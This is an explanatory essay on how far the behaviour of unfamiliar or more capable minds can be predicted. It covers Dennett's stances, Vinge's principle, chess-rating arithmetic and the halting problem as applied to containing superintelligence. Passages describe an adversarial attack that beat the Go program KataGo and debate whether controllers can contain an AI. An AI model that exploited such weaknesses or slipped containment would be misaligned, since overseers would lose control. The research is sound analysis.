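# How far the behaviour of minds very unlike our own can be predicted, and what this means for forecasting advanced AI

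## What it means to predict a mind unlike our own

To predict a mind is to say in advance what it will do. People predict one another all day, mostly with success, which raises the question of how far this skill carries over to minds very different from human ones, such as an alien civilisation or an advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The economist Robin Hanson gave a sceptical answer in June 2021, while defending the probability he had given to one odd way in which alien visitors might behave. He pointed out that human societies apparently harm themselves by fighting wars and ceasing to have children, and that we often have trouble explaining why, so we should not feel very confident about the detailed behaviour of a completely alien civilisation. Broader predictions may be easier than detailed ones. Someone who cannot say what a stranger will do in the next minute may know quite well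 where the stranger will be by evening. Whether Hanson's modesty is justified depends on what one wants to predict, how the mind differs from ours, and what method of prediction one uses.

### Levels of detail

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) imagined an observer who hears one half of a telephone call and tries to predict what will happen next. Mrs Gardner answers the phone in her kitchen, and the observer gathers from her replies that the caller, presumably her husband, will be home within the hour and is bringing his boss to dinner. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way.

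The observer can predict almost nothing about the man's exact actions, such as which lane he will take at the next junction, what he will say in the shop, or which bottle he will choose. It is easier to predict that he will drive, stop somewhere that sells wine, and pay for it. It is also easy to predict the outcome, that within the hour a car will stop on the drive and two people will get out, one of them holding a bottle. At any of these levels, the observer can give probabilities instead of a flat statement. She might say there is a nine in ten chance that the wine arrives and a two in three chance that it is red, and give a small chance to each of the hundreds of bottles on the shelves.

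When a man is driving to a shop, his arrival is much easier to predict than his next turn of the steering wheel, even though it is further in the future, because he will correct for whatever gets in his way. If one road is shut he takes another, and if one shop has closed he tries the next. *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a similar case, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor does not know. The visitor cannot predict a single turn, yet would be just as sure of arriving if the friend lived across town and had to make entirely different turns.

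Dennett also points out that nobody can predict a stock trader's exact purchases or the exact words of a politician's speech, but an observer can be very sure that a particular trader will not buy utilities today, or that a particular politician will side with the unions against his own party. In his chess example, a player usually has many legal moves but perhaps half a dozen worth considering, so an opponent who cannot predict the exact move can still rule out most of the possibilities. All these predictions depend on knowing what the person wants and that they are competent enough to have a fair chance of getting it. We may not know these things about a mind unlike ours.

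### Three ways of being unlike us

A mind may differ from a human one in what it wants, how it thinks or how capable it is. The word "alien" covers all three, but they should be kept separate because a mind can differ in one of these ways without differing in the others.

A stranger from another culture has an ordinary human brain and abilities, but she may follow duties and prohibitions that her host has never heard of. A host who cooks her dinner may be wrong about whether she will eat it but still correctly predict nearly everything else she does that evening.

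An octopus's aims are easy to understand. It moves to a promising spot and then, as *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms* describes, pushes its arms blindly into crevices to feel for shrimp, clams, crabs and fish. It is also fairly intelligent. *Pull or Push?*, a study of octopuses faced with a puzzle, describes them as exploratory feeders that take what food they can find, and novel objects attract them. Their nervous system is what makes them strange. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* puts the count at 500 million neurons, about what one would expect of a dog, with three-fifths of them in the arms. Only about 30,000 nerve fibres connect the brain, the optic lobes and the arms. The brain selects an action and starts or stops it, while the nervous system of the arms supplies the details of the movement. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits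 of convergence*, point out that even an amputated arm goes on exploring. They add that cephalopods, the group to which octopuses belong, evolved their large brains independently of the vertebrates, while living short and mostly solitary lives.

A chess program differs from us mainly in ability. Its goal, to win the game, is one a child can state. The best programs have long played better than any human, but they can do nothing except play chess. They also choose moves differently from us, searching through far more positions than a person could.

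A mind can surprise us because it is more able than we are or because it thinks differently, and the two are easy to confuse. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work on making AI safe, distinguishes them. It uses the term Vingean unpredictability for the fact that nobody can predict exactly what an agent smarter than themselves in some domain will do there. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, you could play at least as well as it did by making those moves yourself. But a program might also baffle us while being worse than us overall, by searching through possibilities that people handle badly. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things are of this sort. Superior ability also makes a mind hard to predict only where it can outperform us. A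 perfect player of tic-tac-toe baffles nobody who knows the basic strategies, because the game is small enough for people to play it perfectly too.

A mind's goals need not follow from its abilities. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that two minds that are very good at predicting the world will tend to agree, since there is only one world to be right about. It argues that if they are very good at steering events, however, they will often steer them toward different outcomes. The claim about prediction is close to true by definition, but the claim about steering is weaker and leaves open how widely the goals of very able minds would differ.

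### How people predict one another

You can try to predict a chess opponent's move by imagining yourself in her position and deciding what you would play. Philosophers call this simulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), you imagine having her beliefs and goals, use your own decision-making process to reach a decision from them, and then attribute that decision to her. The idea goes back to David Hume's and Adam Smith's writings on sympathy, and the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal gave it its modern form in two papers published in 1986.

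Gordon and Heal attacked the view that people rely on a tacit theory of how minds work. If you know that Steve wants a banana and believes there are none left at home but some at the local shop, you conclude that he is going to the shop. On this view, you reach that conclusion by applying general truths about what wants and beliefs lead people to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* likens such a theory to naïve physics, the everyday understanding that leads people to expect a dropped cup to fall. Predicting people this way requires a large stock of general truths, whereas someone who simulates Steve's thinking needs hardly any, because they use their own mind to work out what he will do.

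Philosophers and psychologists still argue over whether people rely more on theory or simulation in daily life, and some defend a mixture. For unfamiliar minds, it matters more that the two methods fail differently. We can revise a theory to fit a new kind of creature if we have enough evidence about it, but a simulation is accurate only to the extent that the simulator's mind resembles the other one.

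One can also predict a thing from how it works, without thinking of it as a mind. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, compared the options by asking how a person might predict the replies of a chess-playing computer. One way, which he called the physical stance, is to start with the machine's actual state and apply the laws of nature, tracing the energy of the input through the circuits until the reply is printed. This would work in principle but be hopelessly laborious in practice. Another way, the design stance, is to ignore the physics, assume that the machine works as its makers intended, and follow the steps of its program. People do much the same when they glance at an alarm clock and say when it will ring, without caring whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This method can fail when the machine isn't working properly. If somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, an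 example from Dennett's later essay, one can predict what it will do only from physics.

Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess programs had already become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, which left a human player with the intentional stance. The player assumes that the computer has certain goals (checkmate, winning pieces) and certain information (where the pieces stand), works out the most rational move given these and the rules of the game, and expects that move. On Dennett's account, the calculation is the same whether or not the computer really has beliefs and desires. He defines an intentional system as anything whose behaviour one can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it.

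This resembles imagining oneself in the opponent's place, and a human player may well do both at once, but the question here is what a rational player ought to do with that goal and that information. Answering it need not involve human habits or feelings. Dennett therefore expected the stance to work even for creatures very unlike us. In his example, explorers on a distant planet find things that move about, multiply and decay but are otherwise completely unlike human beings. If natural selection has shaped these creatures, the explorers can work out what endangers and sustains them, ascribe to them goals and information that would suit those needs, and start predicting their behaviour. He granted that this is a kind of anthropomorphizing, but he called it "conceptually innocent", because the explorers carry over only the categories of rationality, perception and action.

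He also acknowledged several ways intentional predictions go wrong. The predictor may be unable to find out what goals and information the system has. There may be no single best move given those goals, or the predictor may be worse than the machine at finding it. Every real system also has lapses and design flaws, which nobody can foresee by asking what would be rational.

### Where each method breaks down

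Unfamiliar goals cause the most trouble for prediction by imagining oneself in the other's place. The host who asks himself whether he would enjoy the dinner learns about his own tastes rather than his guest's. He can correct for this by learning his guest's customs and imagining again with those in mind, and a user of the intentional stance can likewise ascribe different goals. Neither method works without some way of learning what the other wants. Dennett's planet was a rather easy case because the goals could be assumed to be survival and reproduction. Someone who predicts from the mechanism does not need to know the goals at all.

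Imagining oneself in another's place works less well when the other mind thinks differently, because even with the right inputs, one is still processing them with a human brain. A person cannot reproduce in imagination how an octopus's eight arms control the details of their own movements. The intentional stance still works at a coarse level, and one can safely predict that a hungry octopus will go for the crab. But predicting which arm will move first, and along what path, requires knowledge of the animal's nervous system.

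Barton and Barrett make a more radical objection, that concepts such as planning and executive control come from human psychology, and that researchers who look for them in other species end up treating those species as lesser versions of ourselves. This conflicts with Dennett's view less than it seems to. Barton and Barrett accept describing an octopus's behaviour as intelligent, provided one does not infer that a process like ours produces it. Dennett likewise insisted that a successful intentional prediction does not confirm any particular picture of a system's design. Any disagreement between them is therefore about how to explain behaviour, and has little bearing on how to predict it.

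Neither imagination nor the intentional stance can predict the exact actions of a mind more capable than the predictor's, because both require the predictor to find the good move unaided. This is true even when the two minds are of the same kind. Arbital gives the example of people in the eleventh century who want to cool their house. They could understand a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they lack the facts that would show why it works. They have the same goal as a modern engineer and presumably the same kind of brain. If they trusted the engineer's competence, they could still predict that the house would end up cool.

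Imagination is an unreliable guide to other minds because it produces an answer even when it doesn't apply. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that we cannot know what it is like to be a bat, and Barton and Barrett explain that a person who tries to imagine it ends up with a human idea of hanging upside down in a dark loft. Nothing in the exercise reveals the mistake. This is one route to anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics or mental states to things that are not human. Ascribing the goal of checkmate to a chess program is harmless enough, but expecting it to lose its nerve when its queen is taken is a harmful form of anthropomorphism.

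The habit of attributing humanlike minds to other things is strong and takes little to trigger. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel reported in 1944 that people tend to see intentions in objects that move without any visible cause, and *Rethinking personhood and agency* treats their experiment with moving shapes as evidence that people readily detect agents where none exist. Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo (2010), in *Social Cognition Unbound*, give wrathful gods, fickle computers and selfish genes as examples of nonhuman things described in human terms. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* restates the three causes psychologists usually name: people's knowledge of themselves comes readily to mind when they think about any agent, they want to make sense of their surroundings, and they want company. Of these, the first fits the account of imagination given here.

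There is less direct evidence that imagination is involved. *Imagining Others’ Minds* reports only a correlation between role play and anthropomorphism in children. According to *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour*, nobody yet knows whether anthropomorphism is ordinary mind-reading applied to new objects or something that only partly overlaps with it.

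The mistake is easy to make with the AI systems now in wide use. Developers train a language model to continue text, much of it written by people, and then usually train it further to act as an assistant. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to work towards a task over many steps. Both write fluent prose, so readers easily imagine a human author, although the process that produces the words may resemble human thought very little.

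## Why an abler agent's moves cannot be foreseen although its success can

Much of the thinking about abler minds goes back to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who ran into the problem while trying to write about one. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* he recalls that in 1962, in his last year of high school, he planned a story about the first man to have a computer linked directly to his mind. His younger sister found the plot dull except for the chimpanzee that the scientists would try the device on first. So Vinge wrote about the chimpanzee, and John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, bought the story. Vinge planned a sequel about the human but never wrote it. When he once tried something similar, Campbell sent a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

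Vinge concluded that writers should keep characters cleverer than themselves offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. An author can report that a genius's plan worked, but has to be about as clever as the genius to come up with the plan.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that the writer's difficulty also applies to the real future. He said he would be surprised if technology produced greater-than-human intelligence before 2005 or after 2030. He called that event a singularity, a point at which people must discard their existing models. He thought science-fiction writers had been the first to encounter it, as an "opaque wall across the future".

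This is a bold claim, since it implies that nothing about the later state of the world can be foreseen. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes two people who rejected it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected economic rationality to make some behaviour predictable if many independent agents were competing. Michael Nielsen thought one could at least use the laws of physics to rule out some futures. Neither disputes the more modest claim now named after Vinge.

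### Vinge's principle and a proof of it

According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play, which excludes games as simple as tic-tac-toe. This is because, as with Deep Blue, anyone who knew where the agent would move could play as well as it did. Arbital adds an important qualification, that the programmers of such a machine give up the ability to predict its moves "without machine aid".

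Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, offers a proof for the extreme case of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person. What he sets out to show is that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions such a system will take, even knowing its final goals. His proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
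2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
5. Therefore no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The step from predicting a decision to making it works well in chess, where anyone who can name a move can play it. It works less well where the action takes skill. A spectator may know that a tennis champion will serve to the backhand and still be unable to hit the serve. Even predicting every movement of the champion's arm would not give the spectator the physical ability to reproduce them. The step also assumes that the prediction arrives in time to be used.

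The third premise is more doubtful. A reader commenting on Arbital's page asked whether someone could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by carrying out all its computations on paper. A patient person could do this while knowing hardly any chess, though the reader granted that it would take an unfeasible amount of time. Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second, so a person who worked through one position every second, without sleep, would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. But given unlimited time, anyone who has a deterministic program and its inputs can predict what it does, so the principle concerns what a predictor can do in limited time.

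Vinge's 1993 essay calls a mind that merely thinks faster than ours "weakly superhuman". In principle, a person with enough extra time could reach the same decisions as such a mind by ordinary thought. Vinge contrasts this with strong superhumanity, and asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. Such a dog could not predict us by thinking longer. It would have to follow our workings mechanically, as the patient person does with Deep Blue.

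A predictor who owns a copy of the agent needs neither patience nor insight. She gives the copy the situation that the agent will face and reads off its answer, which will be right so long as the agent does not act at random and she has reproduced the situation exactly. Yampolskiy's proof survives this, because it is about what a person can do, and a person together with a copy of a superintelligence is no longer less able than the superintelligence. In practice, though, the exception is large. Developers of AI systems do have copies, and they can test them. (Undecidability, the fact that no general method can answer certain questions about what programs will do, is a separate limit.)

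*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* reworks the proof so that it does not depend on copying decisions. It argues that an intelligent agent needs a good model of its surroundings, and that a more intelligent agent has a better one. To predict that agent, a less intelligent one would have to capture the better model using its own worse model, which is a contradiction. The essay argues that the weaker agent is unlikely in practice to make up for this with a simpler or faster model, because the pressures that make an agent's model accurate also tend to make it quick and economical, and because artificial neural networks are already much faster than people.

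The reworked proof also has a gap. To predict one decision, the weaker agent needs only the part of the abler agent's model that bears on that decision, and it may know that part just as well. For example, a novice who sees that a grandmaster's king is in check, with only one legal move, can predict that move with certainty.

Yampolskiy's version has this difficulty too. A mind that is smarter than any person overall does not necessarily make better decisions than a person every time. The proof therefore shows at most that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. This matches the subtitle of the version of *Unpredictability of AI* published in 2020, "On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent".

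Forced moves are only the clearest case of an easy prediction. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who looks for cheating in chess by checking how often players choose a computer's favourite moves, has to allow for the others. His slides, University at Buffalo's *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine*, make it the main principle that agreeing with the computer on a clear standout move means much less than agreeing with it when many moves are nearly equal. He puts this into an equation in University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Spring 2025 Week 5* (2025), the notes for one of his courses:

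p_i = p_1 ^ exp((δ_i / s)^c)

Here p_1 is the probability that a player chooses the best move, p_i is the probability of another move i, and δ_i is how much worse the computer rates that move. The numbers s and c describe the player. A player with a low s is sensitive to small differences in value, and one with a high c makes few large mistakes. The probabilities of all the legal moves must add up to 1.

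Suppose there are only two legal moves and c is 1. If the moves are equally good, the basic equation gives each of them 50% (real players do not split ties evenly, and Regan corrects for this). If one move is worse by s, the better move gets 67%, and if it is worse by 2s, the better move gets 80%. A player of fixed skill is therefore easier to predict in some positions than in others.

Yampolskiy also concedes that his result does not rule out statistical predictions that beat chance. He suggests measuring an agent's unpredictability by how much an observer revises her beliefs after seeing its actions, and proposes, as a rule of thumb, that this surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between agent and observer. He does not test the rule, and Regan's equation suggests that it could hold only on average.

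The remaining principle is narrower than Yampolskiy's wording but hard to dispute. Suppose an agent reliably does better than you at a task you could perform just by naming its decisions, and you have to predict those decisions unaided in the time available. Then your guesses must sometimes be wrong, and some of the wrong ones must be worse than what the agent actually does. Otherwise you could do equally well by following your own guesses. The argument doesn't establish how often this happens. A strong chess player might make the moves you expect for most of the game and win because of three you didn't expect.

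### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how we become less sure of an abler agent's exact actions, and more sure of the outcome, as our estimate of its ability rises. The entry makes this idea precise with an imaginary chess program.

Suppose you are playing Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you write down a probability for every legal move. Your probabilities can be well calibrated however little you know about chess. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you give each of them 5%, exactly one in twenty of the moves you rated at 5% will be played, so you are neither overconfident nor underconfident. A better player would put most of the probability on a few sensible moves.

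RandomBlue is a hypothetical opponent that picks each move by a random draw from the probabilities you would have assigned to Deep Blue's possible moves. At every turn, your forecast for its move is therefore the same as the one you would make for Deep Blue. Yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have no such reason to expect to lose to RandomBlue, because RandomBlue cannot draw on any chess knowledge that you lack.

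The probabilities are the same in the two cases but describe different things. Suppose you give 60% to a capture, 35% to a quiet developing move, and 5% to various moves that seem to lose a piece. With Deep Blue, the 5% expresses doubt about your own judgement, since a move that seems to lose a piece may have a point you have missed. With RandomBlue, it is how often the program will play such a move, whether or not the move has a point. The University at Buffalo notes contain a similar calculation for weak human players. Someone with a 5% chance of a losing blunder on each move has a 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%, chance of making at least one in a game of 30 moves.

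Having beliefs about every step does not settle what to believe about the end. Arbital attributes this to our lack of logical omniscience, meaning that we cannot work out everything that follows from what we know. A player who could trace every line of play to its conclusion would know which moves win and would give no weight to the others, so the two programs would no longer differ.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* objected that an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it even when no intelligence is involved. Nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, yet everyone knows that gravity will bring it to the hole. Another reader's reply seems right. If you know the probability of each bounce, you can prove that the ball will reach the bottom without considering where it is going, but you can't conclude from the probabilities of Kasparov's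 moves that he will win unless you also know that he is trying to.

A third reader compared Kasparov to a thermostat. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature while it works, but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. He concluded that foreseeing a result without foreseeing the actions is not strange, because every control system allows it. He was right, but anyone with a record of the room's temperature could say when the thermostat will switch the heating on, whereas an amateur who can see the whole chessboard still can't predict Kasparov's moves, because that takes ability as well as information.

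The two programs also call for opposite reactions to a surprise. Suppose you gave a queen sacrifice a probability of 1%, and it happens. Deep Blue plays the move its search scores highest, so the sacrifice must have scored above every alternative, including the capture you thought best. Most likely, the sacrifice you thought poor is better than the best move you had seen, and your position is worse than you believed. If RandomBlue sacrifices its queen, an unlikely move came up in its random draw. You had good reason to think the move poor, so you can take the queen and expect to win sooner.

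An opponent's surprising move is a bad sign for us only if we have good reason to trust the opponent's ability and we know its aim. A beginner who gives up a queen has nearly always blundered. If we don't know how strong the opponent is, the same move could be a blunder or part of a good plan, and we have to weigh how likely a weak player and a strong player each are to make it.

*Belief in Intelligence* raises the same puzzle about two human players. Yudkowsky says that he plays too weakly to tell Kasparov's chess from that of an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Asked to predict either player's next move, he would name the best move he could find, so his guesses would be the same for both. Since his belief that Kasparov is the better player doesn't change these guesses, he locates its content in the forecast that the game will end in one of the enormous number of positions that count as wins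 for Kasparov. That forecast can turn out false, so the belief is more than an admission of ignorance.

### What the numbers look like

Chess players have a scale for this forecast. The Elo system gives each player a rating, and converts the difference d between two ratings into the stronger player's expected score per game:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The formula gives the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half. For a gap of 400 points, the expected score is 1/1.1, or 0.91. For 800 points it is 1/1.01, or 0.99. Because draws count towards the score, it can be higher than the chance of winning. For example, a player who wins 82 games in a hundred and draws the other 18 scores 0.91.

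A spectator who guesses the stronger player's moves and is right half the time will get about 20 right in a game of 40 moves. If each guess is independent of the others, her chance of getting all 40 is 0.5^40, or about one in 1.1 trillion. Even if she were right nine times in ten, she would foresee the whole sequence in only 1.5% of games. But if the players were 800 points apart, she could predict the result and hardly ever be wrong.

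This comparison makes the principle look somewhat stronger than it is. Any long string of details is improbable, whoever produces it, and a game between two equal beginners is just as hard to guess move by move. The gap in skill makes the result easier to predict. Between equals, the expected score is 0.5, and the spectator can foresee neither the moves nor the winner.

A computer can realistically guess a person's chess move about half the time. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a family of neural networks trained on the games of amateurs at different levels to predict such players' moves. The networks predicted the human move between 46% and just over 52% of the time. Stockfish and Leela, two of the strongest chess engines, never did better than 46% at any human level tested. For players rated 1100, who are fairly weak, *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022)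 puts Maia above 50% and Stockfish at only about 35%.

Being far better than someone at chess does not enable a program to predict that person's moves. Stockfish looks for the best move, and weaker players often play something else. Adding a search through future positions, which makes most engines strong, made Maia worse at predicting people. *Maia-2* (2024) tried to model players of every level together, replacing Maia's nine networks with one trained on 169 million games. Regan's model can also predict mistakes, and it rates an inferior move as the most likely in 10 to 20% of positions.

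Researchers have also measured prediction in the other direction, by programs that imitate a stronger one. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) compared several networks trained on the choices or evaluations of Stockfish, which was rated 2689 in the same tournament. One network picked Stockfish's move in 22% of positions and was rated 1075. Another picked it in 37% and was rated 1467, and a third picked it in 40% and was rated 1521. The researchers' own design agreed with Stockfish only slightly more often than the third, at around 41%, but its rating was about 200 points higher. An imitator's strength evidently depends a great deal on which moves it gets wrong.

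A closer imitation can play very strongly. The largest network in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), which also learned from Stockfish but does not search, had a tournament rating of 2299, compared with 2711 for Stockfish. By the Elo formula, it would still score only about 0.09 points per game against Stockfish. These predictors are networks rather than humans, and ratings from the two tournaments are not comparable. But both sets of results fit the narrower form of Vinge's principle, in which approximate prediction is possible but the remaining errors have serious consequences.

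Deep Blue is a weaker example of predictable success than its fame suggests. It won the 1997 match against Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5, according to University at Buffalo's *Chess and Informatics*. That is a score of 0.58, which corresponds to a lead of just under 60 points under the Elo formula. Six games are too few to measure a rating, but a lead that small would not have let anyone be sure that Deep Blue would win a particular game against Kasparov, though an amateur could be sure of losing to it. Predicting the winner with confidence requires a large gap in ability, but even a small gap is enough to make some of the abler player's moves unforeseeable.

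Today's engines have a much larger lead. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish a rating of 3652 and Leela 3444 as of April 2026, while the highest rating any human has reached is 2882. Engines and people earn their ratings against different opponents, so the difference is only a rough guide, but it suggests that Stockfish would have an expected score of almost 0.99 against a human at that peak rating.

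### How far chess can be trusted as a model

Chess makes success look easier to predict than it is in most other settings, partly because everyone knows what the players want. Deep Blue's programmers built it to search for winning positions, so they could be confident of its aim without knowing its moves, and Kasparov's career was evidence of his aim. The first reason Yudkowsky gives for being able to predict the result of Kasparov's game is that he knows Kasparov's goals. When an agent's goals are unknown, great ability makes the outcome harder to predict, because an able agent can bring about many more outcomes than a feeble one. A goal can sometimes be inferred from what an agent has already achieved, and Arbital suggests predicting more of the same, but this requires a record of past results and assumes that the goal won't change.

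The players also start with equal forces. In *when do brains beat brawn in chess*, an amateur rated about 1100 played Stockfish after removing some of its pieces. He put his chance of winning with equal forces at 1 in 1.3 million. When Stockfish started without a rook, he needed about 20 games to get a draw and 30 more to win. Strong players can do better. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon played six games against the engine Komodo, which started each one without a knight. He lost the first and won the other five.

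The defenders reply that these engines had not learned to play from behind. Stockfish chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will answer well, so it is poor at setting traps for opponents who won't. Leela's developers have since trained versions specifically for such handicaps. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that one of them, playing without a rook, won 39 blitz games against grandmasters in the world's top 50, drew 11 and lost 9.

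That result depends on the time limit. In classical games, with 90 minutes a side instead of three, the same program won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against much weaker opponents, whose ratings averaged 2166. The report estimates its strength at 2909 in blitz and 2321 in classical games. If those estimates hold, a player rated 2714, the average of the grandmasters in the blitz games, would score about 0.9 points a game against it in classical games. A big enough disadvantage can therefore reverse the forecast, and how big it must be depends on the agent's training and on how long its opponents have to think.

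A single rating also hides weak spots. A story quoted in *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (apriiori, 2025) has a character describe the difference between two players as many small arrows, one for each kind of position, that mostly point the same way. People judge some kinds of position better than engines do. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows a blocked position in which White has extra pieces but no way of using them. A person can see that Black will draw by moving the king back and forth, but Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until its search reaches the point where the game would end under the rule limiting play to 50 moves without progress.

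Not every program fails in such positions, which chess players call fortresses. The neural network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) finds the only drawing move in one fortress and correctly evaluates the position as a draw. A reader who commented on the Stockfish essay thought that Stockfish's developers could fix the problem too, but that fortresses are too rare for the fix to prove worthwhile in their tests. The essay acknowledges that such misjudgements also occur in real games and that beginners can see some of them. It argues that Stockfish still beats every human opponent, so an engine can dominate without understanding every position. The same argument appears in the debate about AI risk, and it holds for as long as the weak spots are hard to find or hard to reach.

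In work that began in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and their colleagues found a weakness in KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human. They trained an opponent by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones, which it then surrounded and captured. It won nearly every game this way, although it otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and beat KataGo himself. Forecasts based on the usual ratings would have strongly favoured KataGo in these games.

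Defenders can point out that the discovery required a copy to practise on, which a real-world opponent may not have, and that developers can train a program against a known trick. Retraining has only partly helped, because later attackers found new ways to beat the retrained programs. In this case, a weaker player with access to a copy could foresee what a far stronger one would do and exploit it, and Vinge's principle has to allow for that exception.

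Finally, chess has a closed set of rules. A novice who cannot foresee a program's moves still knows, as Arbital points out, that it will not reach out and upset the board. She could list every legal move and assign each a probability, and she knows that the game must end in a win, a loss or a draw. Outside games, nobody has such a list. Arbital argues that this supports the principle, because richer surroundings give an able agent more options that its observers have not thought of. Even a tic-tac-toe program would be hard to foresee if it could get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. But the lack of a list also makes success harder to forecast. In chess an observer knows in advance what counts as winning, but in most other domains she would have to discover what the agent counts as winning before she could predict that it will win.

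## What stays unpredictable even when the mechanism is known

Even a predictor who has an agent's complete program and can run a copy of it faces some obstacles. The program may run forever without settling the question, or the copy may take as long as the agent to reach an answer. The agent may also work out the prediction and defy it, or be trying to predict what the predictor will do.

### Programs that may never stop

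Some programs finish and others go on for ever. Running a program shows which sort it is only if it finishes, since one that is still going after a year might stop tomorrow. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can do better. No program can take any other program, together with its input, and always work out correctly in a finite time whether that program will stop. This is the halting problem, and the proof runs as follows:

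1. Suppose somebody has written such a program, the checker.
2. Use it to build another program, the contrarian, which takes the text of any program and has the checker work out whether that program stops when given its own text as input.
3. If the checker's answer is "it stops", the contrarian goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "it never stops", the contrarian stops at once.
4. Give the contrarian its own text. Whichever answer the checker produces, the contrarian does the opposite.
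5. The checker is therefore wrong about at least one program, which contradicts the first step.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended the halting problem result to other questions about programs. Suppose a method could always tell whether a program correctly adds two numbers. For any program P and its input, we could write a new program that runs P on that input, discards the result, and then adds the two numbers it receives. The new program adds correctly exactly when P stops, so the method would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Rice's theorem is that no method can always decide whether a program has a given property, if the property concerns what programs compute and some programs have it while others don't. The theorem does not cover facts about a program's text, such as its length.

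Both theorems are about what a program does given unlimited time. Whether a program will do something within its next billion steps is always decidable, because one can run it for that many steps. The halting problem therefore doesn't rule out any forecast with a deadline, though the forecast may still take too long to compute.

Greater intelligence would not remove the limit. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that any machine must obey the laws of physics, and that as far as physicists know, no physical process can compute anything that a Turing machine (the simple model of a computer in Turing's proof) cannot. A more capable predictor might settle many more cases than we can, but it would still have no general method for settling them all.

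In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied the halting problem to a superintelligent machine. They imagined a controller that examines the machine's program and its input, which may be as complicated as the state of the world, and lets the program run if and only if it will not harm people. Such a controller needs a procedure for deciding whether any given program is harmful. But a program could carry out some harmless calculation T and then harm people if T finishes. Deciding whether this program is harmful means deciding whether T finishes. No procedure can do that for every calculation, so the procedure the controller needs cannot exist.

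This shows only that nobody can sort all programs into harmful and harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program on any input. They infer that containing the machine would require solving the harm problem for every program.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published the following month by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, points out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. It adds that engineers have proved far more elaborate programs correct, including an operating system. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER also rejects the added assumption, because designers could build a very able system that does not run arbitrary programs.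 A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program too, but people choose their calculations for reasons, which makes them partly predictable.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can prove things about restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not be restricted in this way. They may well be right, but this is a judgement about engineering and does not follow from the halting problem.

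Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment strictly, requiring the controller to allow every harmless program as well as stop every harmful one. The theorem does not apply to a controller that blocks whatever it cannot prove safe, but such a controller will also block some harmless programs. They expect practical methods to be approximate, with an error rate that can be made very small but not zero.

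Proofs about particular programs can still be very hard to find. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, the Turing machines that write the most symbols before stopping of any with the same number of internal states. The record five-state machine, found in 1989, writes 4,098 symbols and stops after 47,176,870 steps. When they wrote, about 40 other five-state machines seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved it. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, completed the proofs in 2024 and confirmed the record. Every machine was eventually settled, as CSER's reply would lead one to expect, but this took 35 years even though each machine's full description fits on one line.

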